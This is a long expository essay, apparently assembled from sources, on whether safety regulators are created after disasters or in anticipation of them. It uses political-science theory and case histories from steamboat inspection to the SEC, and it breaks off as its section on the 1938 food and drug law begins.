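# Crisis-Driven and Anticipatory Creation of Regulatory Institutions

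## Crisis-driven and anticipatory regulators: definitions and the basic problem

A safety regulator is a public body that oversees a dangerous activity, such as flying, selling medicines or running a reactor, and can usually force the people doing it to follow its rules. Many of the best-known regulators were created or given new powers after disasters. The US Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) after a series of mid-air collisions. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than a hundred people, Congress required drugmakers to show that a new medicine was safe before selling it. Other regulators were created before the harm they guard against had occurred. Britain has licensed fertility clinics since 1991, although no catastrophe in a clinic preceded the law. These cases raise the question of whether states create regulators with real powers only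 after people are harmed, or whether harm is just the most common of several reasons to create one.

Scholars of regulation often assume that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals, a view that *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 drug law, calls a commonplace. The triggers it lists have little in common. They include Upton Sinclair's book *The Jungle*, which eased the way for the food and drug law of 1906, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and the birth defects that the sedative thalidomide caused over several years. A claim that covers a book, a sudden accident and a harm that emerged over years is hard to test, so its terms need to be defined first.

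A crisis-driven institution is a public body that a state created, or gave its main powers, in response to a harmful event. An anticipatory institution is a public body or treaty regime that governments set up before the harm it exists to prevent has occurred on a serious scale. Some institutions follow a non-catastrophic shock, which is a sudden event, such as a launch, a birth, a book or a product release, that changes the political agenda without mass harm. The cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, hurt nobody. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists it, along with mad cow disease, among the events behind a sharp rise in European opposition to genetically modified organisms, which ended in a de facto moratorium, but how much Dolly contributed is unclear. A body that follows such a shock is still anticipatory, because the harm has not occurred, but the shock gave its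 founders an impetus that forecasts alone do not provide.

Three questions sort most cases.

- What harm had occurred by the date of the founding law? The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 looks like the origin of American nuclear regulation until one notices that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dates from 1975.
- Who suffered it? The Fukushima accident of 2011 harmed people in Japan, and Germany, where it harmed nobody, decided to close all its reactors.
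- What powers followed? A new office with a disaster in its founding speech may be able to do no more than write reports.

The first question needs some care when the harm was old and hidden. In the Tuskegee study, researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The public learned of it in 1972, and Congress passed a law on research with human subjects two years later. Although the harm was gradual, Congress acted in response to the sudden news of it.

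### A ladder of powers

The term "regulator" covers bodies with very unequal powers. A useful way to rank these powers is by how much choice they leave the regulated firm or laboratory.

| Power | What the body may do | What the firm may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Gather and publish evidence | Ignore it |
| Advice | Recommend rules or changes | Decline |
| Disclosure | Require reports of tests, accidents or plans | Carry on, once it has reported |
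| Inspection | Enter premises, examine records, test equipment | Carry on, unless the findings lead to an order |
| Licensing | Forbid the activity without prior permission, and attach conditions | Nothing until it has the licence |
| Power to stop an activity | Suspend or ban what is already going on | Appeal |

An advisory body has only the powers on the first two rungs. Binding powers begin at inspection and include the legal authority to license, inspect, order changes, stop an activity or impose penalties. Disclosure requirements fall in between, because they compel reporting but do not regulate conduct. Premarket approval is licensing applied to goods, and it bars anyone from selling a product until a regulator has reviewed evidence about it.

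Regulatory bodies do not always acquire powers in the order the ladder lists them. The US National Transportation Safety Board can compel witnesses and documents after a crash, but it can only recommend what airlines and the FAA should do next. The ladder also measures only legal powers, and an agency with the authority to close factories may close very few if it has a staff of five.

### How a proposal becomes a law

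The most widely used account of why a state acts when it does comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy and published his theory in 1984. According to *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), the theory holds that three "streams" run through a political system at once, each largely independent of the others. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to see as the government's responsibility. Statistics, complaints about existing programmes and sudden events all add to it. The policy stream consists of proposals that officials, academics and campaigners draft and revise, often for years. The politics stream consists of elections, the balance of parties, pressure from interest groups and the public mood.

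Major change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon called this short period a policy window. Policy entrepreneurs, another of his terms, are people who spend time and money tying their preferred proposal to whatever problem has just caught attention. Attention usually shifts before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so the proposal has to exist before the window opens.

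An invented example shows how the streams meet. Private ferries cross a river, and nobody inspects them. Insurers have recorded a rising number of accidents for years. An engineer in the transport ministry has drafted a bill that would license the ferries and let an inspector hold an unsafe one in port, but the owners are friends of the government, so the government does not introduce it. In spring, an election brings in a party with no ties to the owners. In June, a ferry capsizes within sight of the capital and forty people drown. The engineer takes the bill to the new minister within a week, and parliament passes it by autumn.

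The same ferry disaster, with the same forty deaths, could have led to a different institution if it had happened at another time. If the ferry had sunk before the engineer wrote the bill, the minister would probably have appointed a commission of inquiry, and the newspapers would have lost interest by the time it reported. If it had sunk before the election, the owners might have had to accept only an advisory council on ferry safety.

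Kingdon's theory explains how an issue reaches the agenda, but not why many issues that get there never become law. Signé describes later work that splits the policy window into an agenda window, in which problem and proposal meet, and a decision window, in which party numbers and vetoes settle whether anything passes. Anyone studying regulators needs both, because an issue can get a hearing without leading to a statute. Researchers have also been criticised for using the framework without enough rigour. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 3,459 articles between 2014 and 2022 that cited it and found that only 334 applied it. They also quote an earlier review, which concluded that researchers shared Kingdon's vocabulary but not definitions. The framework is good for describing a case after the fact but much weaker at predicting the next one.

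### Focusing events

Kingdon used the phrase "focusing event" for anything that pushed a problem into view, whether a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own bad experience. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, narrowed the term in *After Disaster* (1997), which examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same moment, so anyone who wants to keep it quiet has little time to do so.

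The definition excludes some very large disasters. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) tested the COVID-19 pandemic against it and concluded that the pandemic did not fit, because experts had expected something like it, it unfolded over months, and it had no particular location. Birkland's wording also includes events that hurt nobody and only suggest a danger. When asking whether harm is necessary, it is clearer to reserve "focusing event" for events that did harm and call the others non-catastrophic shocks.

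The word "potential" also matters because, as Birkland (2019) concedes in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, nobody can tell how focal an event was until its effects have appeared. He has generally allowed two years for this. If an observer calls an accident a focusing event because a law followed it, then the claim that focusing events produce laws is true by definition and explains nothing.

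An event has more effect where the public already cares about the issue, the cause is clear and organised groups are ready to use it. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, compared natural disasters with industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated their field. Interest groups then mobilised, some to widen the argument and some to contain it. How they mobilised depended on the type of event and on the policy community, meaning the officials, firms, experts and campaigners who regularly work on the subject.

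Two of Birkland's cases show the difference. When the Exxon Valdez struck a reef in 1989, Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for fourteen years, so positions and people were already in place. The spill ended the deadlock. The accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results. Its effects were hard to see, and nuclear policy was already polarised.

Organised groups can therefore help or hinder policy change after an event. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of American school shootings, which repeatedly draw attention but seldom change policy because rival groups fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem. They also cite research in which accumulated experience created opportunities for policy change, while single events rarely did. Birkland later argued that events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but do not create policy by themselves. His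 early statistical work measured how much attention followed an event but not what people said about it, so it is better evidence about agendas than about the powers of agencies.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Regulators that wait for an event may act only after a technology has become hard to change, a problem that David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that avoiding a technology's bad effects requires knowing that it has or will have them while it can still be changed. These two conditions rarely occur together. As quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*, Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

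Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could have altered its design or use with little trouble, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the effects, but so much else has developed around the car that changing it means changing those things too. A crisis-driven institution is created late, when the harms are well known but the industry is entrenched, while an anticipatory one is created early, when the industry is easier to change but the harms are hard to predict.

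His answer was to stop relying on forecasts and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list related advice, such as keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment before it sets in. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that a planner who can predict nothing cannot know how much of it is worth buying. If ignorance in 1908 was total, nobody could have known how much to spend on monitoring air pollution.

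Croy responds to the dilemma by arguing that ignorance is a matter of degree and not total. The consequences of the electric car in 1990, for example, were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908. This seems right, and it makes the dilemma less severe for anyone designing a regulator. A legislature with a rough idea of a danger has grounds for the less intrusive measures, especially disclosure and inspection, which would also supply the knowledge it lacks. Licensing or prohibition is justified only if the forecast is better or the possible outcome is worse.

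### Warning shots, fire alarms and warning signs

The dilemma would be easier to resolve if some event revealed the danger while change was still easy. Writers on catastrophic risk call such an event a warning shot, but they disagree about what the phrase means. A topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss) by making people worry about future catastrophes. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, a post on the same site, says that nothing bad happened in a warning shot, since otherwise people would call it a disaster.

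The most useful definition lies between these. A warning shot is an event that makes a larger future danger credible while leaving time to act on it, whether or not the event hurt anyone. A harder objection in the same post still applies to this definition. Calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation, and one person can see a warning in what another considers a minor fault that engineers can easily patch.

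"Warning sign" is the broadest of the three terms. It covers anything that raises concern about a danger, including a persuasive book or a publicity campaign, so every warning shot is also a warning sign.

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people in a group fear looking foolish more than they doubt the smoke. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it makes the danger common knowledge (everyone knows that everyone knows), so people can leave without embarrassment. Grace (2021), replying to the essay, interprets its thesis as the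 claim that no development in AI will ever serve as such an alarm for the risks of highly capable systems.

The distinction matters in legislatures, where an event may convince most members privately and still fail as an alarm because each of them waits for someone else to move. Even an alarm that everyone hears may not be enough. The 2026 essay *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* notes that turning a warning shot into policy may depend on a well-formed response with well-placed advocates, which is what Kingdon calls the policy stream.

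### The selection problem

Most of what people believe about disasters and regulators comes from a biased sample. Histories of famous agencies begin with a crash or a poisoning, so people remember each agency together with its disaster. These accounts leave out disasters that produced no agency and agencies created without a preceding disaster.

Some invented figures show how much this can distort. Suppose a country has had 200 serious accidents and has 20 safety agencies, 16 of which followed one of the accidents. A historian who starts from the agencies finds that 80% of them followed an accident and concludes that accidents lead to regulators. Another, counting just as correctly from the accidents, finds that 8% led to an agency and concludes that they hardly ever do. The other four agencies show that harm is not strictly necessary for creating a regulator, but they do not show how much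 it helps. Estimating that would require knowing how many hazards had hurt nobody and what share of those acquired a regulator, and nobody keeps such a list.

Frequent accidents also make it harder to tell whether a disaster led to an agency's creation. Where something goes wrong every year or two, almost any agency will be founded shortly after a disaster, and its founders will naturally mention that disaster whether or not it changed a vote. Birkland's studies deserve extra weight because he starts from events and examines what followed. But this method misses agencies created without such an event, which are the hardest to judge because a regulator that succeeds in preventing a disaster looks, from outside, the same as one guarding against a danger that never existed.

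## Agencies created after disasters in transport, workplaces, the environment and finance

The histories of famous agencies show how long legislators took to act, what powers officials already held and what the new agency could do once it opened, but they cannot show how often disasters lead to new regulators. In the United States, steamboat boiler explosions led to the first federal safety regulation.

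### Steamboats

High-pressure engines suited the western rivers, where fuel was plentiful and skilled engineers were scarce, but their boilers often burst. One historian estimated that the explosions killed 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826, and several other states followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains that these laws had little effect because each applied only to travel within one state, and the boats crossed state lines.

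Congress's early debates on steamboat safety followed boiler explosions, as *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) recounts. After the Aetna exploded in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13 people, a bill reached the House but did not pass. After the Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded. An inspection bill still failed in 1832. A Senate committee report that year said that "Congress have nothing to do" with whether a vessel ran on wind or steam. *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard* (Voulgaris) quotes this passage to show how reluctant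 legislators were to regulate.

Early in 1838, the Senate passed a passenger safety bill at President Van Buren's urging. The House had not yet acted on it when the Oronoko exploded on the Mississippi on 21 April, killing more than 100 people. Four days later, the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati in front of onlookers. Voulgaris puts the dead at 136, and Langlois and colleagues put them at 151. A disaster on a third boat, the Pulaski, killed more than 100 people in June. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law on 7 July.

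Under the Act, an owner needed a licence to run a steamboat and an inspector's certificate to get the licence. Federal judges appointed the inspectors. But an inspector came only when the owner called him, and the owner paid him five dollars a visit. He had no standard beyond his own opinion for judging whether the boiler was sound. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour, and courts were to treat any explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But few people sued, partly because owners seldom had money to pay.

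The House moved soon after the Moselle explosion, but that timing is weak evidence that the explosion led to the law, because explosions were so common that any law would have closely followed one. Multiplying the rates that Langlois and colleagues give for 1838 yields about fourteen explosions on the western rivers that year, more than one a month.

Congress tried again fourteen years later. Accounts differ on how many people had recently died in steamboat explosions. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, gives more than 700 deaths in seven explosions over eight months, while Voulgaris gives a similar number for 1847 to 1852. The Langlois figures imply about 240 explosion deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the eight-month total is hard to believe unless it includes deaths on other waters or from fires and collisions.

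On 30 August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a law that put passenger steamers under salaried federal inspectors, overseen by nine supervising inspectors. Western shipowners had asked for the government to pay for inspections. Every year an inspector had to test each high-pressure boiler by filling it with water at one and a half times its permitted working pressure. Inspectors licensed engineers and pilots and could revoke those licences. They could also summon witnesses, refuse a certificate and call for repairs between annual inspections.

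Langlois and colleagues compared explosions per mile travelled before and after each Act, allowing for the long-run trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. The 1838 Act had no detectable effect. After 1852 the explosion rate was about 65% below what the other factors predicted. The inspectors may not account for all of that drop, because better pumps and water gauges came into wide use in the same few years, and travel had been getting safer per mile since the 1820s.

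The 1852 inspectorate did not cover boats that carried only freight, and no single official oversaw its nine supervisors. In April 1865 the steamboat Sultana, with a legal capacity of 376, exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prisons. As many as 1,800 died. An Act of February 1871 put a supervising inspector general in Washington over the nine districts, extended regulation to nearly all steam vessels and required masters and chief mates to hold licences. *Written in Blood* (Voulgaris, 2026) presents this Act as a consequence of the Sultana disaster, but almost six years separated the two, so other causes are possible.

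Inspectors with real legal powers could also fail to prevent disasters. In 1904 the General Slocum burned in New York's East River a month after passing an inspection, and more than 1,000 people died. President Theodore Roosevelt dismissed the inspectors involved, and new rules required better fire hoses and a lifejacket for every person aboard.

### The Titanic

Britain's Board of Trade, the department responsible for merchant shipping, regulated lifeboats long before the Titanic sailed. In 1894 it issued a table that set the number of boats by a ship's tonnage. The top category covered ships of "10,000 and upwards" and required 16 boats. In 1894, the largest emigrant steamer was just under 13,000 tons. The Titanic was over 46,000 tons, but the rules required lifeboat space for only 962 people. She had space for 1,178 and was carrying 2,201 people when she sank on 15 April 1912. More than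 1,500 died.

In *Board of Trade's Administration*, the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry asked why nobody had updated the table for eighteen years. Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser until 1911, had thought it wrong to regulate such a safe form of travel "as long as the record was a clean one". He also argued that ships were getting stronger and carried wireless, that more boats would clutter the decks, and that the extra crew to man them would have nothing else to do. Lord Mersey, who led the inquiry, found these arguments strong but held that they did not excuse the delay.

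By then other officials had begun to doubt the table too. In February 1911, after questions in Parliament about the Titanic's sister ship, the Board asked its senior officers to draft a longer scale. Its chief ship surveyor proposed one that would have given the Titanic enough boat space for everyone aboard on the night it sank, although an allowance for watertight compartments could have cut that to 1,750 places. The old table was still in force when the Titanic sailed. The inquiry noted in *Powers of the Board re Design of Vessels* that the Board apparently had no real power to supervise the compartments.

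Some responses to the sinking came much faster than others. The US Navy sent cruisers to look for ice off Newfoundland for the rest of 1912, according to the U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center's *International Ice Patrol History*. Two vessels of the Revenue Cutter Service, a forerunner of the Coast Guard, took over in 1913 and radioed the position of icebergs to passing ships. By 1 August 1912 the minister responsible had told the House of Commons that he was revising the Board's safety rules, according to the UK Parliament's *Loss of Steamship Titanic*.

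A treaty came later, 21 months after the sinking. Delegates from 13 countries met in London and signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) on 20 January 1914. According to the National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*, ships had to carry lifejackets and lifeboat places for everyone aboard and pass inspections during construction and every year afterwards. Larger classes of vessel had to keep continuous radio watches. The convention also gave the ice patrol an international footing.

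The First World War then began, and only five countries ratified the 1914 convention. *History of life-saving appliances requirements*, from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, confirms that it never came into force. Its 1929 successor came into force in 1933, according to Ships & Ports' *The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, which adds that Britain, France, the United States and the Scandinavian countries had meanwhile written many of the 1914 rules into their own regulations. International law on lifeboats therefore took effect 21 years after the Titanic sank, while the ice patrol, which placed no obligations on anyone, started within a year.

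### The FAA and the NTSB

American aviation already had a regulator when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon on 30 June 1956, killing all 128 people on board. Federal officials had licensed pilots and certified aircraft since 1926, under a law that Congress passed at the industry's urging, according to the FAA's *Brief History*. Airline executives thought the public would not fly in large numbers until someone enforced safety standards. By the 1950s, one civilian agency ran air traffic control and enforced the rules, while another wrote them and investigated accidents. No single authority controlled both civil and military flights. Traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, and the two airliners had been flying in uncongested airspace under rules that made pilots responsible for spotting other aircraft.

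Planning for reform had begun before the Grand Canyon collision. In February 1956 President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis to study the country's aviation facilities. According to *Air Law*, a contemporary comment in the *Michigan Law Review*, Curtis's report of May 1957 suggested an independent agency by 1959. Congress responded that year with a smaller measure, a modernisation board under General Elwood Quesada. *Federal Aviation Act (1958)* connects the board's creation to public alarm over the collision.

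In April and May 1958, two more collisions, this time between airliners and military jets, killed 61 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for a Federal Aviation Agency on 21 May, the day after the second collision. The FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* describes Eisenhower's 13 June message asking Congress for such an agency. He signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August, and Quesada's new agency opened on 31 December. It took over safety rulemaking as well as air traffic control and could manage civil and military traffic as one system.

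The Federal Aviation Act came almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision and three months after the second collision of 1958. Neither interval alone measures how long the reform took. The 1958 collisions, which involved military aircraft, exposed the exact fault that the bill was meant to correct, but the proposal for an independent agency was already a year old. The FAA's history of its founding lists both the collisions and the approaching arrival of jet airliners as reasons for the Act, and jets would have strained the old system even if there had been no crashes.

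The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, came out of an administrative merger and was not a response to any particular crash. President Johnson wanted one department to coordinate transport policy, and Congress authorised it in 1966. When the Department of Transportation opened on 1 April 1967, accident investigation moved from the old aviation board to the new NTSB, and the FAA joined the department under its present name.

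The National Transportation Safety Board was originally in the same department as the FAA, whose conduct its investigators often had to examine. Congress made the Board fully independent through the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, reasoning that investigators could not work properly inside an organisation they might have to criticise. The Act did not give the Board power to order safety changes.

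### Coal mines

On 6 December 1907 an explosion in a coal mine at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 men and boys, the worst mining disaster in American history. Mine safety was almost entirely the states' responsibility. A federal law of 1891 had set ventilation rules and barred operators from hiring children under 12, but it applied only in the territories.

Congress created the Bureau of Mines in May 1910, two years and five months after Monongah and six months after a fire at Cherry, Illinois, killed another 259. *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*, published by today's mine regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), also cites a longer-term cause, a decade in which more than 2,000 coal miners died each year. The Bureau could study explosions and recommend safer methods, but its staff had no right to inspect mines.

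Congress took 59 years to turn that research office into a regulator that could impose fines, and most of the steps came after further explosions.

- In 1941, after several large explosions in 1940, federal inspectors gained the right to enter coal mines. They had no federal rules to enforce once inside.
- In 1947, after 111 men died at Centralia, Illinois, Congress adopted safety standards for soft-coal and lignite mines. An inspector who found a violation could notify the operator and the state. The standards expired after a year.
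- In 1952, seven months after an explosion killed 119 at West Frankfort, Illinois, inspectors gained the power to order miners out of a mine in imminent danger. Operators still paid no fine for breaking a safety standard, and mines with fewer than 15 workers were exempt until 1966.

The 1952 law shows that a disaster can shape a regulator's powers as well as prompt their creation. Its drafters concentrated on preventing major disasters, so its strongest power covered dangers that could kill many miners at once. Most mining deaths, however, occurred one or two at a time, under falling roofs or between machines, and often in small mines that the law did not cover.

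On 20 November 1968 an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, a few miles from Monongah, killed 78 miners. President Nixon signed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act on 30 December 1969. According to MSHA, the Act required four inspections a year at every underground coal mine, extended coverage to surface mines, made fines mandatory for all violations and added criminal penalties for wilful ones. Hilda Solis, a later labor secretary, credited Farmington with changing the course of mine safety, Mining Monthly reported. That is fair for the enforcement powers, but the Act's health standards and its benefits for miners with black lung, a disease caused by coal dust, owe at least as much to the tens of thousands of West Virginia miners who went on strike over the disease in February 1969.

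The Bureau of Mines was responsible both for developing mineral resources and for policing the companies that mined them. In 1973 the Interior Department moved enforcement into a separate agency to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. In 1977 Congress transferred that agency to the Department of Labor and renamed it the Mine Safety and Health Administration.

### The Triangle fire

New York had employed factory inspectors since 1886, but far too few for the number of workshops in the city. On 25 March 1911 a fire broke out at the Triangle Waist Company, which made blouses on the top three floors of a Manhattan building. A locked door blocked one way out of the ninth floor, the fire escape collapsed, and the fire department's ladders were too short. The fire killed 146 people, most of them young immigrant women.

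The state legislature set up a Factory Investigating Commission on 30 June, three months later. The Commission could enter factories and compel testimony but could not order an owner to unlock a door, so on paper it was weaker than the inspectorate that had already failed.

The commission nonetheless changed the law faster than the Bureau of Mines did. Its chairman, Robert Wagner, and vice-chairman, Alfred Smith, led the majorities in the two houses of the legislature, so they could both hear the evidence and advance the bills. They widened the inquiry from fire to sanitation, child labour and working hours. Between 1912 and 1914 the legislature passed more than thirty laws, including requirements for fire drills, sprinklers in tall factories and doors that stayed unlocked during working hours. In 1913 it reorganised the state's Department of Labor and created an industrial board that could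 write binding safety codes. An advisory body can evidently be enough when its members also control whether their advice becomes law, but few commissions meet this condition.

### Oil, a burning river and the EPA

Americans most often associate the founding of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with two events in 1969, neither of which killed anyone. On 28 January an oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California, and the oil fouled more than 50 kilometres of beaches and killed thousands of birds, fish and marine mammals. On 22 June an oil slick on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland caught fire and burned for less than half an hour.

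The river had burned about a dozen times since the 1860s, and a fire in 1952 had done far more damage than the one in 1969, but public attitudes had changed by then. *Time* magazine illustrated its report on the river with a photograph of the 1952 fire, and the story spread across the country. Cleveland's voters had already approved a $100 million bond issue in 1968 to clean up the river.

Federal action had begun earlier too. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, on the harm pesticides did to wildlife, appeared in 1962. Congress passed a clean air law in 1963 and a water quality law in 1965. These laws left most decisions to the states. *Silver Linings* (Matejova, 2023) points out that the federal government had let the offshore oil industry run its own operations with no plan for a large spill.

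Matejova asks whether a disaster like the Santa Barbara oil spill is a trigger, meaning one of several events that could have led to the same result, or a critical juncture, which sends institutions down a path they would not otherwise have taken. She accepts that the spill partly accelerated existing trends, but argues that it also redirected a president who had taken office days earlier and had not focused his campaign on the environment.

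Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act on 1 January 1970. The law created a council to advise the president and required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their plans. Nixon created the EPA separately, through a reorganisation plan he sent to Congress in July 1970, so Matejova's statement that the act later established the agency is not quite right. The EPA combined offices for air, water, pesticides and radiation from several departments, and it opened on 2 December, 22 months after the blowout. Its strongest powers came from the clean air law of December 1970 and the clean water law of 1972.

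The spill seems to have been a trigger for the EPA's creation more than its cause. Most of the agency's staff already worked for the government when it was created, and federal pollution law had been growing for a decade. The spill does more to explain why a president with little previous interest in pollution acted so quickly.

### The Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission

A financial crisis has no clear toll and often no clear end, which makes the lag between the crisis and a new agency harder to measure. In October 1907 depositors rushed to withdraw their money from New York's trust companies, lightly regulated rivals of the banks, and the Knickerbocker Trust closed. The United States had been without a central bank since 1836. The Treasury could deposit money in banks, and groups of banks could pool their reserves, but the rescue depended largely on the financier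 J. P. Morgan, who persuaded other bankers to lend.

In May 1908, seven months after the Panic of 1907, Congress set up a National Monetary Commission to study the problem and allowed groups of banks to issue emergency currency. The Commission's chairman, Senator Nelson Aldrich, proposed a reserve association that bankers would control. The Democrats, who distrusted Wall Street, won the 1912 election and rewrote the plan with a public board in Washington at the top. President Wilson signed the Federal Reserve Act on 23 December 1913, six years and two months after the panic.

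The Federal Reserve Act created regional reserve banks that could issue currency and lend to member banks in trouble, and it gave a board in Washington power to examine and supervise them. Authority was divided between the board and the regional banks, and together they did too little to stop the bank failures of the early 1930s. Congress shifted control decisively to the board in 1935.

The stock market crash of October 1929 also led only slowly to the creation of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Before the crash, states policed the sale of shares, starting with Kansas in 1911, and the New York Stock Exchange wrote its own rules. Share prices fell by almost 90% between 1929 and 1932. The Senate began hearings in 1932, and in 1933 its counsel, Ferdinand Pecora, drew front-page coverage by questioning leading bankers about how they had sold bad securities to the public.

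By May 1933, thousands of banks had failed and Franklin Roosevelt had replaced Herbert Hoover. A law passed that month required companies to disclose their finances before selling new securities and put the Federal Trade Commission in charge. A second law, on 6 June 1934, created the SEC, which could register and discipline exchanges, demand regular reports from listed companies, pursue manipulation and suspend trading. The SEC came four years and seven months after the October 1929 crash, and could as reasonably be traced to the Depression, the election or the Senate hearings as to the crash itself.

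### How powers accumulate

Steamboat and mining regulators gained their powers in steps, as American drug regulators did through the laws of 1938 and 1962. The early measures in each field were weak, but not always for the same reason. In 1838 members of Congress disagreed about whether bad boilers or careless engineers caused steamboat explosions, which made it hard to write a standard for boilers. Experts could not yet fully explain mine explosions either, so creating a research office was a sensible response. Under the mine laws of the 1940s, however, inspectors could do no more than record the hazards they recognised. Opposition from mine owners, and from states that ran their own inspections, is a more likely reason for this weakness than ignorance.

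It is harder to say whether a weak first agency helps or delays the creation of a strong one. The Bureau of Mines trained inspectors and collected evidence that later laws relied on, but it also let Congress claim for decades that it had acted on mine safety. The famous cases don't include agencies that stayed weak. *Policy Shock* (2017), a collection of studies of crises in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance, finds responses ranging from cosmetic gestures that hide inaction to reorganised institutions and tighter standards.

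Some new agencies were strong from the start. The FAA and the EPA inherited staff and legal authority from older offices, and the federal government had a year of experience with securities disclosure before the SEC opened. If that earlier work is counted, these agencies also gained their strength over time.

The lags below measure the time from the disaster usually named as the cause to the law, the treaty's signature or, for the EPA, the agency's opening. Choosing an earlier or later event would change several of the lags by years.

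| Event and deaths | What followed | Lag | Main power gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moselle explosion, 1838 (136 or 151) | Steamboat Act, 1838 | 10 weeks | Licence tied to inspection, with no standards |
| Steamboat explosions to 1852 (total disputed) | Steamboat Act, 1852 | Months | Pressure tests, licensing of engineers and pilots |
| Sultana explosion, 1865 (up to 1,800) | Steamboat Act, 1871 | 5 years 10 months | Central control, nearly all steam vessels |
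| Panic of 1907 | Federal Reserve Act, 1913 | 6 years 2 months | Emergency lending, bank supervision |
| Monongah explosion, 1907 (362) | Bureau of Mines, 1910 | 2 years 5 months | Research only |
| Triangle fire, 1911 (146) | Factory Investigating Commission, 1911 | 3 months | Investigation; binding codes from 1913 |
| Titanic, 1912 (over 1,500) | SOLAS convention, 1914 | 21 months | Lifeboats for all, but never in force |
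| Crash of 1929 | SEC, 1934 | 4 years 7 months | Disclosure, oversight of exchanges |
| Grand Canyon collision, 1956 (128) | Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | 26 months | Unified airspace control and rulemaking |
| No single disaster | NTSB, 1967; independent by the 1974 Act | None to measure | Investigation and recommendations |
| Farmington explosion, 1968 (78) | Coal Mine Health and Safety Act, 1969 | 13 months | Mandatory fines, criminal penalties |
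| Santa Barbara spill, 1969 (none) | EPA, 1970 | 22 months | Combined pollution offices, stronger laws soon after |

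## Whether disasters cause regulation or pass bills already drafted

The lag between a disaster and a law shows how long legislators took to act, but not what they would have done without the disaster. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) cites a large literature on how crises spur regulation, but still describes its own cases as "arguably crisis-driven". That caution makes sense, because a disaster may prompt someone to write a bill where none existed, lead a legislature to pass a bill that had stalled, or lead legislators to rewrite a bill they would otherwise have passed in another form.

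Comparing the bill before and after the disaster helps to separate these effects. The disaster very probably inspired any clause that appears only afterwards and deals with that particular kind of accident, but it did not inspire clauses already in the draft. The comparison also covers who was blocking the bill, whether they gave way after the disaster, and whether anything else could have moved them. Anyone can check the text in archived drafts, but the bill's prospects are harder to judge because nobody can observe the vote that would have taken place without the disaster. By this method, the collisions of 1958 did not prompt the drafting of the Federal Aviation Act, though they may well have got it passed.

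### The food and drug bill before the poisonings

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 suits this method well because Cavers, a lawyer who helped draft the original bill, wrote the Act's history within months of its passage. His paper, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, records the votes and the changes to the text in detail, though he calls himself a biased judge.

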